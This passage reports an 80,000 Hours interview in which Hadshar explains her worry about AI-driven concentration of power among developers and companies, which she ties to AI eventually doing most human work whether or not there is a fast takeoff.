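Not everyone who fears concentrated power relies on a fast takeoff. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar whether her worry required extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion. Hadshar said that a large explosion could open very big gaps between AI developers, but that she expected significant gaps even without one. She also expected "messier and more continuous dynamics" to matter a lot, as some companies become much richer and people can no longer work out what is happening. Her main worry was that AI would eventually do most human work, and she said she would not be very concerned about extreme power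 concentration if AI stayed at its present level forever.
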